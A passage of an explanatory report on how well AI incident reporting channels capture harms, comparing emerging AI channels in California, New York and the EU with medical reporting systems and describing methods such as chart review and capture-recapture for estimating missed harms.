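# Testing whether AI incident reporting channels capture the harms they exist to catch

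## How a harm becomes a report, and the channels that exist for AI

An AI incident reporting channel is any way for a person or company to tell a responsible body about a harm or danger involving an AI system, such as a web form, hotline, mailbox or legal filing. These channels exist because users, patients and employees often learn of failures before anyone with authority over the product does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists uses for this information, including preventing a repeat of the same harm, spotting new kinds of risk and pricing insurance.

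Medicine has had such channels for more than sixty years. The UK set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, to collect suspected side effects of medicines. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created the reporting databases FAERS, for drugs, and MAUDE, for medical devices. It runs VAERS, for vaccines, jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Manufacturers have legal duties to report, but otherwise these systems rely mostly on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors and patients choose to submit reports. Each entry records only a suspected cause. The alternative is active surveillance, in which investigators search records or samples for harms without waiting for a report. The FDA does this in its Sentinel system, using insurance claims and health records.

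The obvious way to judge a channel is to count the reports it receives. Unfortunately the count reveals very little. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes up how readily people report, how much they use the system (its "exposure") and how often each use does harm. Roughly:

reports = exposure × harms per use × share of harms that people report

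A hundred reports a year might be half of 200 harms or 1% of 10,000. If no reports arrive, the product could be safe, or people could be unable to find the form.

Entries in an incident database can differ in what they count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Each 2024 entry was one person's suicide. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. Those 12 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations, so the rise from two entries to 12 is a poor guide to how the number of harmful conversations changed between the two years.

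What matters is the share of harms that get through.

### The five stages

In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The scribe leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. Another doctor, relying on the note, prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction.

Before anyone can act on this as an AI harm, someone has to notice it and connect it to the software, which is hard because an incomplete note looks like a doctor's carelessness. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, asked 124 people, most of them quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders, whether they had met an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading in the past year. Of these, 31% had, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure, even though it is their job to know. The survey is small. Automated monitoring does not fully solve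 the problem either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents in closely monitored services, and a clinic has much less information to work with.

Next, the person who has made the connection must report it, which takes time, some willingness to get involved, and knowledge of where to write. The channel's rules must then allow the report. If the law does not class the scribe as a medical device, a channel for device malfunctions may reject the report even if the injury is real. At intake, staff or software must receive the report, record it and give it a case number. Finally, at triage, someone decides how serious the report is and who should handle it. If a reviewer treats the allergy case as a clerical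 error, it will go to the wrong team and nobody will examine the scribe.

The capture rate is the share of the harms a channel exists to catch that reach someone able to act on them, correctly described. It is the product of the five pass rates:

capture rate = p(noticed) × p(reported) × p(admitted) × p(recorded) × p(correctly triaged)

Each rate covers only the harms that passed the previous stage, so the rates can be multiplied even when the stages influence one another. The starting group is all the harms the channel exists to catch, including any its rules exclude. Otherwise, a channel could have a perfect admission rate even if its rules excluded most of those harms.

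Suppose, with invented numbers, that people notice half of all relevant harms and connect them to AI, that they report a fifth of those, that the rules admit 60% of the reports, that intake records 80% of what the rules admit, and that triage gets 70% of the recorded cases right. Then:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0336, or about 3.4%

Out of 1,000 harms, people notice 500 and report 100. Of those reports, 60 qualify under the rules, 48 are recorded at intake, and about 34 reach the right official in recognisable form. Four of the five steps keep at least half of the cases that reach them, but the channel as a whole misses more than 96% of the harms.

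Doubling the share of people who report would raise the result to 6.7%, while perfect triage would raise it only to 4.8%. Yet the office running the channel is likely to work on triage, because that is the part it can see. An audit of its 48 case files would show that staff mishandled about 14, but the files would not reveal the 900 harms that nobody reported.

Opening more channels helps only up to a point, because if people notice only half the harms, no number of channels can capture more than half. In aviation, the early stages are easy, since a bird in an engine is hard to overlook or to blame on anything else. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration. One central system brought in most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied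 7% of the total and added detail to another 7%. Few AI harms are as easy to notice and attribute as these collisions.

The capture rate doesn't account for false alarms. A channel could catch nearly every harm and still overwhelm its staff with inconsequential reports, so anyone running one needs to track false alarms too.

### The channels open in December 2026

No single body collects reports of AI harm. What exists is a patchwork, and most of it is new.

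| Channel | Who reports | Who receives | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California incident portal | Frontier developers, the public | Office of Emergency Services | Open |
| New York incident mechanism | Frontier developers, the public | Department of Financial Services | Law takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU filings on general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | Duty applies |
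| EU filings on high-risk systems | Providers | National authorities or AI Office | Duty applies on paper; most of its subject matter does not yet |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | The database's editors | Open |
| OECD monitor | Nobody directly; it draws on news | OECD | Running |
| Company forms | Users | The company itself | Open, with no common format |
| Whistleblower channels | Employees | The employer or a public authority | Open |
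| US medical-device reports | Manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians, patients | FDA | Open |
| ECRI's network | Healthcare staff and organisations | ECRI | Open; AI pathway since August 2026 |

California's channel comes from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, which are those trained with the largest amounts of computing power. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, a category the law limits to a few grave kinds of event. Cal OES must review developers' reports but is only authorised to review the public's, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from shortly before it passed. A report must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.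 This is routine for a company with lawyers, but a member of the public has to find the legal definition and then argue the case, often about the inner workings of a system they have never seen.

From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and governor a yearly summary, without names, of the incidents it has reviewed. It is not required to review reports from the public, so some of those reports may never appear in the summary.

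New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules for frontier developers, and the law firm Davis Polk confirms that developers will send their incident reports to that department. According to the wording IRMI reproduces, the public will also be able to report incidents and must supply the same four items as in California: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

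The EU AI Act creates two reporting duties, which are at very different stages. One requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and where appropriate to national authorities (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The chapter containing this duty has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

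The other duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, and that authority must notify the Commission immediately. Some providers report to the AI Office instead. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these are the providers under the office's exclusive supervision, including companies whose AI system runs on their own general-purpose model.

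Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but on the most natural reading it binds almost nobody yet, because the duty to report falls on providers of high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the July 2026 amendment, delayed those rules and the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. Even then, the rules will mostly not cover systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

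The system for receiving reports is also unfinished. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, as of summer 2026 only a limited number of member states, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, and the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73. Neither duty gives the public a form for reporting incidents. People can complain that a company has broken the Act, and the AI Office may use its powers in response, but they must allege a breach of law when they may know only that something went wrong.

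Mengesha and colleagues object that EU reports go to different parts of the system and that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish them. They are right about publication, but they slightly overstate the lack of consolidation, since national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident. They also found no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York that mandated AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. China is a borderline case. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 regulation that requires generative-AI services to give users a way to report problems and to report illegal content to the government, but illegal content only partly overlaps with harm.

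Outside government, the best-known channel is the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a case, including a near miss, and editors filter submissions before publishing them. The database has a leaderboard of contributors to encourage more submissions. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society, which suggests that companies are not using it to share what they know. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that detects incidents by scanning news coverage, so it relies on journalists to notice and report them. Both collections draw on the press, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harms. Neither operator can order a company to fix anything, so an entry leads to action only if someone able to act happens to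 read it.

Chatbot users will probably look first for a button or form inside the product. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a way to contact them, although an ordinary support address would seem to satisfy that. These forms matter because a developer's legal deadline for reporting an incident starts when it discovers the incident, which may happen through a user's complaint. The developer then triages a report about its own product. For employees, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process, and it protects certain staff who go to the state's attorney general.

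In healthcare, existing channels cover some AI products. If an AI-enabled product is legally a medical device, reports of injuries and malfunctions go to the FDA, as they would for an infusion pump. But much of the AI in hospitals is not obviously a medical device. In ECRI's survey, respondents encountered ambient scribes most often (37%), ahead of clinical chatbots and decision support built into health records (31% each).

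ECRI has run a free, confidential Problem Reporting Network for medical devices since 1972. In August 2026, according to *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026), it added an explicit pathway for suspected AI errors, incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour, whether or not they reached a patient. A clinician can therefore report a problem with an AI scribe without first settling whether it counts as a device or waiting for someone to get hurt. ECRI promises to triage and investigate every submission and to tell the sender what it found. It is not a regulator, so when it finds a hazard it sends recommendations to manufacturers, hospitals and agencies, which decide whether to act.

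## Measuring how much a channel misses

A channel's own files can't show how much it misses, so researchers need a second source of information about the same harms. They can count the harms independently and compare totals, search records for harms and check which were reported, or use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases appear on neither.

Medical studies mostly measure underreporting, the share of harms that are never reported. This gives only an upper limit on the capture rate. If 94% of harms go unreported, the capture rate is at most 6%, and mistakes at intake and triage can lower it further.

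### Comparing reports with an independent count

The 94% figure comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of studies that estimated how many drug side effects go unreported. Each study looked hard for side effects by another route, such as sending a questionnaire to the doctor of every patient who had taken a new drug, and then checked how many had reached a local, regional or national reporting system. The review covered 37 studies from 12 countries, with no restriction on method or setting. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

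The 94% is an unreliable basis for estimating total harms from the number of reports. If a channel misses 94% of harms, each report stands for about 17, but at 82% it stands for fewer than six, and at 98% it stands for 50. An official with 100 reports could therefore infer about 560 harms or 5,000 using rates from the middle half of the evidence.

A median across drugs, countries and methods also does not measure how much any one channel misses. The most careful work on a single channel concerns VAERS, the US system for reports of harm after vaccination. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) compared VAERS with the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), which links vaccination data to the electronic health records of several large American healthcare organisations. The VSD is a form of active surveillance, so it can include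 cases that nobody reported.

They chose two conditions. One was anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction. VSD researchers had searched the records behind about 25 million vaccine doses from 2009 to 2011 and confirmed each case from the patient's chart. The other was Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. For each vaccine, the calculation was a simple division:

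share reported = VAERS reports per million doses ÷ VSD cases per million doses

| Condition and vaccine | VSD cases per million doses | VAERS reports per million doses | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, measles-mumps-rubella | 5.14 | 1.31 | 25% |
| Anaphylaxis, chickenpox | 5.77 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Anaphylaxis, pneumococcal (confirmed reports only) | 2.86 | 0.38 | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis, pneumococcal (all matching reports) | 2.86 | 0.77 | 27% |
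| Anaphylaxis, seasonal flu | 1.53 | 0.2 | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 pandemic flu | 2.11 | 1.6 | 76% |
| Guillain-Barré, 2009 pandemic flu | 6.08 | 1.33 | 22% |
| Guillain-Barré, 2009 pandemic flu, military men aged 17–44 | 6.08 | 3.35 | 55% |
| Guillain-Barré, 2009 pandemic flu, civilian men aged 17–44 | 6.08 | 0.93 | 15% |
| Guillain-Barré, HPV | 0.36 | 0.23 | 64% |
| Guillain-Barré, 2012–13 seasonal flu | 4.94 | 0.59 | 12% |

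The calculation assumes that VSD patients resemble other Americans, that the VSD finds nearly every case, and that researchers defined a case the same way in both sources. Because it doesn't check whether the people in VAERS are the ones who were ill, a mistaken report raises the apparent share as much as a correct one.

The two pneumococcal rows show how much this matters, because a looser count doubled the channel's apparent performance. The lower figure counts only reports that met a formal case definition or carried a physician's diagnosis. The higher figure counts every report that matched the search terms, and it covers slightly different years.

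Small case counts also make these estimates unreliable. The 64% for the HPV vaccine depends on a VSD rate calculated from one case of Guillain-Barré in 2.8 million doses. A second case would have cut the figure to 32%.

Still, some of the spread is probably real. For the pandemic vaccine, military men produced 3.6 times as many Guillain-Barré reports per dose as civilian men of the same ages. That ratio doesn't depend on the VSD, though it is based on only five military and eight civilian reports. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy explains it, and suspect the campaign to promote VAERS during the pandemic explains the 76% for anaphylaxis. The 12% for Guillain-Barré after seasonal flu vaccine is probably too low, because the calculation divides reports by doses shipped, and clinics don't use every dose.

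The comparisons above use totals. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took the more laborious approach of tracing individual problems. It surveyed staff at a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about ten kinds of device, including infusion pumps, anaesthesia machines and replacement heart valves. It asked what had gone wrong in 1984 and whom the hospital had told. It then contacted that organisation, and each one after it, until it found that the report had reached the FDA or gone no further.

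Chelimsky (1987) presented the survey's results to Congress in *Medical Devices*. Scaled up to all hospitals of this type, the survey identified 1,175 problems. Hospitals had reported about 593 of them, roughly half, to an outside organisation. Manufacturers had 12% in their central files, and the FDA had less than 1% in its files.

The study's starting count includes only problems that hospital staff had noticed, remembered and thought worth mentioning, so the share of all device problems that reached the FDA was presumably even lower. The result may not hold for devices in general, because GAO chose ten that experts considered problem-prone. It is also old, and the rule requiring manufacturers to report took effect only in December 1984, at the very end of the year the survey asked about. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) nonetheless predicted that the rule would help only slightly, because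 manufacturers cannot pass on reports they never receive.

GAO's tracing is more useful for designing a test of an AI channel than the 99% figure. Comparing totals would have shown that the FDA was missing 99% of problems. By following each message, GAO also found that half the problems were never reported outside the hospital, and that reports of most of the others were lost before they reached a manufacturer's head office.

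### Searching records for harm

Reviewers who read patients' charts can find harms that a survey of staff would miss because the staff failed to recognise them. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice used chart review to test the incident reporting systems that hospitals run for their staff.

For the earlier test, HHS OIG drew a random sample of 780 patients discharged from hospital in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Nurses searched the charts for evidence of harm, while other checks flagged new diagnoses made during the stay and patients readmitted within 30 days. Physicians then reviewed the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 harms, of which 128 were serious and 174 were temporary but needed treatment.

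HHS OIG then described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether the hospital's incident reporting system had captured it. The 189 hospitals that replied all had such a system, and their replies covered 293 events. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reports that the systems had captured 40 of those events, or 14%.

Hospital administrators also explained why they thought each event had gone unreported. They said staff probably had not regarded 62% of all the events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not in this case. HHS OIG calculated that reporting all of that second group would have raised the capture rate from 14% to 38%. Even if staff had never forgotten to report or been too busy, they would still have missed most of the harm because of what they thought the system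 was for.

The 14% could be too low or too high. Hospitals were answering about two years after the events, and some may have lost the paperwork or withheld it for fear of liability, which would make the figure too low. Chart reviewers find only harm that left evidence in the chart. If the physicians missed harms that staff had also missed, the true share was below 14%.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Its independent count, *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), found that 25% of Medicare patients were harmed during their stay. In 2023 HHS OIG asked hospitals what their systems had recorded, and it published the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered for 266 harms. They had missed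 49%, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. They had definitely captured the other 94 harms, or 35%. Counting the unclear cases as captured would raise that to 51%.

Although 35% is much higher than 14%, it is a poor measure of how often nurses and doctors report harms, because the later review gave hospitals credit for harms found by any surveillance system, including those that need no report from staff. Reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured harms, and real-time patient monitoring had flagged 40%. Fierce Healthcare calls the later results more encouraging than the earlier ones, while HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of its work on the subject, describes them as similar to its findings of more than a decade before. HHS OIG's reading is the safer one given this difference in method, though the 35% does suggest that hospitals find more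 harm when they look for it.

A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured harms to an outside authority, but hospitals had reported only five. An authority that relied on those mandatory reports would have seen about 2% of the 266 harms.

### Why the rates differ

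One might expect people to report the worst harms most reliably. The evidence for this is poor.

Some reporting channels capture a larger share of serious harms than of minor ones. In the general-practice studies that Hazell and Shakir could compare, doctors failed to report 95% of all side effects but 80% of the more serious ones. The gap is wider for vaccines. Miller and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which VAERS received reports of 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine but under 1% of rashes after the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine.

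The pattern does not hold in hospitals. Hazell and Shakir found that underreporting of serious side effects there was still 95%. In the 2012 review, hospital systems captured two of the 18 harms that ended in death or permanent disability. HHS OIG found no statistically significant difference between the capture rates for serious and temporary harms in that review or the 2025 one. In the GAO study, hospitals were less likely to report a device problem to anyone outside the hospital if it had injured a patient, and one of the problems they did not report outside involved a death.

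A better explanation of the pattern may be how easily people can recognise the cause. When a child develops polio just after a polio vaccine, people readily suspect the vaccine. When an elderly patient on blood thinners bleeds to death, it can look like bad luck, and the 2012 review found four such deaths that no incident system had captured. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 harms from catheters, perhaps because these harms are so common that they no longer look like incidents. If this is right, AI channels can't be relied on to capture even severe harms, because a suicide, a missed diagnosis or an unfair refusal of a loan nearly always has several possible causes besides the software.

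The figures also differ because they measure different parts of the reporting process. The 14% covers reporting from a patient's bedside to the hospital's own database. GAO's figure of less than 1% covers reporting all the way to a federal regulator, but starts from problems that someone had already noticed. Hazell and Shakir's 37 studies mix reporting to local, regional and national destinations. Averaging these figures would be meaningless. A capture rate for an AI channel will also be hard to interpret unless its publisher explains which harms it covers, how investigators found them and whom the reports had to reach.

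### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

When no independent count exists and nobody can search the records, comparing two incomplete lists can still reveal gaps in each. A 1990 law required American hospitals and nursing homes to report deaths involving medical devices. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) compared the death reports that these facilities sent the FDA over four years with those sent by manufacturers. The manufacturers' reports included about 5,000 deaths that the facilities had not reported, although the law may have required them to.

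That comparison gives a minimum for the number of deaths the facilities missed, because it leaves out deaths that neither side reported. Researchers can try to estimate those from the overlap between the two sides' reports, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals.

Suppose list A contains n1 harms, list B contains n2, and m harms are on both. The unknown total is N. If getting onto list B has nothing to do with being on list A, then list A should contain the same share of list B's cases as it does of all cases, give or take some chance variation:

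m / n2 = n1 / N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Take an invented example in which a regulator has 120 reports of harm, a hospital network has 80, and 24 cases are on both lists. The regulator has 24 of the network's 80 cases, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all cases, then its 120 reports come from a total of 400:

N = 120 × 80 / 24 = 400

Between them, the two lists contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different harms. The other 224 are on neither.

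The simple formula tends to give answers that are too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when there is no overlap. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction that largely removes both problems:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the same lists, this gives 121 × 81 / 25 − 1, or about 391. The correction is small here, much smaller than the uncertainty due to chance. With only 24 shared cases, the usual 95% interval runs from about 280 to 500.

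Miller and colleagues cite a 2001 study that used the method on VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. The study estimated that VAERS had received reports of 47% of the cases of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, that followed rotavirus vaccination.

The method depends on conditions that are easy to break. Both lists must cover the same kind of harm in the same place and period. Someone must also be able to tell when two entries describe the same event, which is difficult if reports are confidential or leave out names. If staff in the example missed eight of the 24 matches, the estimate would rise from 400 to 600.

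The most important condition is independence, and for AI databases it fails badly. Suppose again that there are 400 harms, but newspapers cover only 160 of them, and two databases collect all their cases from newspapers. One picks up 120 of the 160 and the other picks up 80. Since the first has three quarters of the covered cases, it should also have three quarters of the other's 80, so they will share about 60. The formula then gives:

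N = 120 × 80 / 60 = 160

This is a good estimate of the number of harms that newspapers covered, but it is far too low for all harms because the 240 that never made the news could not appear on either list. The larger database would therefore appear to capture 75% of harms when it actually captures 30%.

The existing AI databases are close to this case. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two public collections as of May 2024: the AI Incident Database, with 657 incidents, and AIAAIC, with 905. AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's cases, and the most common sources were The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times.

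Pairing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would not solve the problem. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the monitor, and they judge that the two probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, which would make the estimate of missing harms too low. Duplicate entries in the monitor push the estimate up. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an event can become a separate entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles that described no specific event. An analyst who skipped this step would see a long list with little overlap and greatly overestimate the number of missing harms. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

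With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some kinds of dependence between them, but they still cannot count harms that had no chance of appearing on any list. It would be better to pair lists that miss harms for different reasons, for example a news-based database and the harms that reviewers found in a random sample of hospital charts.

### Applying the methods to AI

Nobody appears to have published a capture rate for an AI reporting channel. Mengesha and colleagues write that public databases capture only a fraction of AI harms, but they do not estimate the fraction.

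Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm contains most of what is needed to estimate how much a channel misses. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and had published data on how often different models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly and multiplied these rates by the estimated number of American users. They estimated that there were about 4 million harmful conversations in 2025, and found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database for the same year.

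Dividing one number by the other would not give a useful capture rate, because both numbers would need to use the same definition of harm. The 4 million are inadequate replies, and most of them probably led to no injury that a journalist or database editor could have recorded. Mengesha and colleagues say that such conversations rarely get into a database unless someone is physically harmed.

In an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of generative-AI cloud incidents. This is the closest thing to a measurement of what monitors miss inside companies. Monitors might eventually have caught some of those incidents if people had not reported them first. The figure also covers only incidents the companies knew about, so it excludes any that neither people nor monitors noticed. It can't be used for a capture-recapture calculation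 because it assigns each incident to one source and doesn't show how many incidents both sources caught. A company could fix this fairly easily by recording, for every incident, whether the monitors raised an alert and whether a person reported it, even if the second signal came too late to be useful.

Another option is to study a few sites closely. In 1986 GAO recommended that the FDA explore a voluntary scheme in which a representative sample of hospitals would report device problems directly to manufacturers. The health department replied that similar efforts in 1980 had stalled because hospitals were reluctant and money was short. GAO thought hospitals had since become more willing and the scheme might cost no more than the existing system. Investigators could apply the same idea to AI scribes by looking for every error at 50 representative clinics that use them, then checking which of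 those errors had reached a national channel.

For chatbots, the counterpart of chart review is reading a random sample of conversation logs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company draws 50,000 conversations at random from 10 million, and trained reviewers find 20 in which the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. That implies about 4,000 such conversations among the 10 million. If users sent in 60 valid reports of such advice from the same 10 million conversations, they reported about 1.5% of the cases. Because the estimate rests on only 20 cases, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from roughly 1% to 2.5%.

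The sample must be random. If reviewers read only the conversations a monitor flagged, they will learn how often the monitor raises false alarms but not what it misses. Finding no harm in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. If reviewers find no harm in 3,000 conversations, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 1,000.

Chatbot logs contain what the chatbot wrote but usually not what the user did next, so a reviewer can identify dangerous advice more easily than an injury. What a reviewer can detect also depends on which records are available. In the earlier example of the AI scribe that left out a penicillin allergy, a reviewer who compared the recording of the consultation with the draft note would spot the omission. With only the patient's chart, the reviewer would see an allergic reaction but no sign that the software had contributed to it.

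It also matters who reads the records. In the hospital studies, an outside inspector chose the patients and commissioned the review. But conversation logs belong to the company whose product is being examined, and that company has an interest in a low count.

The greatest drawback is the loss of privacy, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names with codes or combine the data, and they cite research on attacks that re-identify people. Asking users for permission would be more respectful, but the sample would no longer be random, because those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Software could screen the conversations first, but its mistakes would distort the count unless people checked a sample of the conversations it marked harmless. Rarer harms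 also require opening more private conversations. To find 20 cases of a harm that occurs once in every 100,000 conversations, reviewers would need to go through about two million.

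## Why people who see a harm do not report it

Records can show how many harms go unreported, but they rarely show why people kept quiet, so researchers have mostly asked them. The largest body of this research concerns health professionals who suspected that a medicine had caused a side effect.

### The "seven deadly sins"

In 1976 William Inman, a British physician who had helped run the Yellow Card scheme, proposed reasons why doctors do not report adverse drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) lists them as complacency, diffidence, ignorance, indifference, lethargy, greed, and fear or guilt. Inman amended the list in 1986 and 1996, and others have added to it, so versions differ.

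*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses an expanded version to sort the reasons professionals gave in 65 studies published between 2007 and 2021. For each reason, the last column shows the average share of respondents who gave it in the studies where it came up.

| Reason | What it covers | Studies (of 65) | Average share of respondents |
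|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognising a side effect, or not knowing what to report, how or where | 56 | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, putting it off, forgetting | 55 | 33.3% |
| Complacency | Believing that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market | 30 | 28.6% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion | 29 | 26.9% |
| Insecurity | Believing it is nearly impossible to be sure the drug was the cause | 22 | 34.4% |
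| No form | Having no reporting form to hand | 22 | 37.4% |
| Legal fears | Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 19.5% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 18 | 23.5% |
| Money | Wanting payment for reporting | 14 | 22.2% |
| No obligation | Thinking that reporting is not one's responsibility | 12 | 20.9% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing after earlier reports | 6 | 29.4% |
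| Ambition | Saving cases to publish | 2 | 15.9% |

The reasons rank differently in the two columns. Only a third of the studies mention missing forms, but respondents in those studies blamed them almost as often as ignorance. The number of studies that mention a reason probably depends partly on what researchers thought to ask.

"Ignorance" also covers failures at two stages. A nurse may not recognise a side effect, or may recognise it but decide not to report it because they think only serious ones count. Better forms could help only in the second case.

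The review updates one from 2009, in which Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues covered 45 studies, largely from Europe. Both reviews found that knowledge and attitudes mattered far more than age, sex or profession. The newer studies come mostly from Asia and Africa, so their agreement with the older ones is reassuring, but the same research group produced both reviews and sorted the answers in much the same way.

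The underlying studies are weak. Of the 65, 45 were cross-sectional surveys, which question people at a single point in time, and 14 did not state their design. Only three compared professionals who had reported with others who had not. None described the people who did not respond, and a doctor who ignores a questionnaire about reporting may well ignore reporting forms too. García-Abeijon and colleagues got similar results from the better half of the studies, but even a well-run survey records only what people are willing to admit, and it is easier to admit being too busy than being afraid of blame.

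People give slightly different reasons for not reporting when they are asked about particular cases. *Medical students as adverse drug event managers, learning about side effects* describes a Dutch project in which student teams looked for side effects in patients and reported what they found. The treating doctors agreed that these side effects were worth reporting. In 56 of 65 cases the doctor explained why they had not reported the side effect themselves, and together they gave 146 reasons. Half concerned knowledge and attitudes, and nearly all the others were excuses. Indifference alone accounted for 33 of the 146, and nobody mentioned litigation. Many of these doctors still did not see what a report would add.

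Knowing where to send a report also seems to matter. *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals* found that Ugandan professionals who knew whom to tell had 1.7 times the odds of having reported in the past year. Some may have learned where to report by reporting, so the effect of knowing could be smaller.

Patients give some of the same reasons as professionals, but in different proportions. Costa and colleagues found only 13 studies of why patients do not report. Ignorance came up in ten, where between 11% and 73% of respondents gave it as a reason. Lethargy came up in six, where at most about 17% gave it, roughly half the average among professionals. The surveys were very different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that telling people a form exists will increase public reporting more than shortening the form will. Some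 patients also assumed that reporting was the doctor's job. In the focus groups for *Qualitative Study of General Public Views towards Adverse Drug Reactions in Lithuania*, every participant had suspected a side effect at some point, and none had reported it, however severe.

Patients who do report are also unrepresentative. In all three studies that found a link with education, better-educated people were more likely to report. Single studies found the same for people with higher incomes and for city dwellers.

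### What has raised reporting

The strongest evidence comes from a trial in northern Portugal, reported in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras and colleagues, 2006). The trial randomly assigned whole areas rather than individual doctors, which made trained doctors less likely to influence colleagues in the comparison group. In four areas, with 1,388 doctors, trainers offered one-hour visits tailored to gaps that an earlier study had identified. Another 11 areas, with 5,063 doctors, received no visits.

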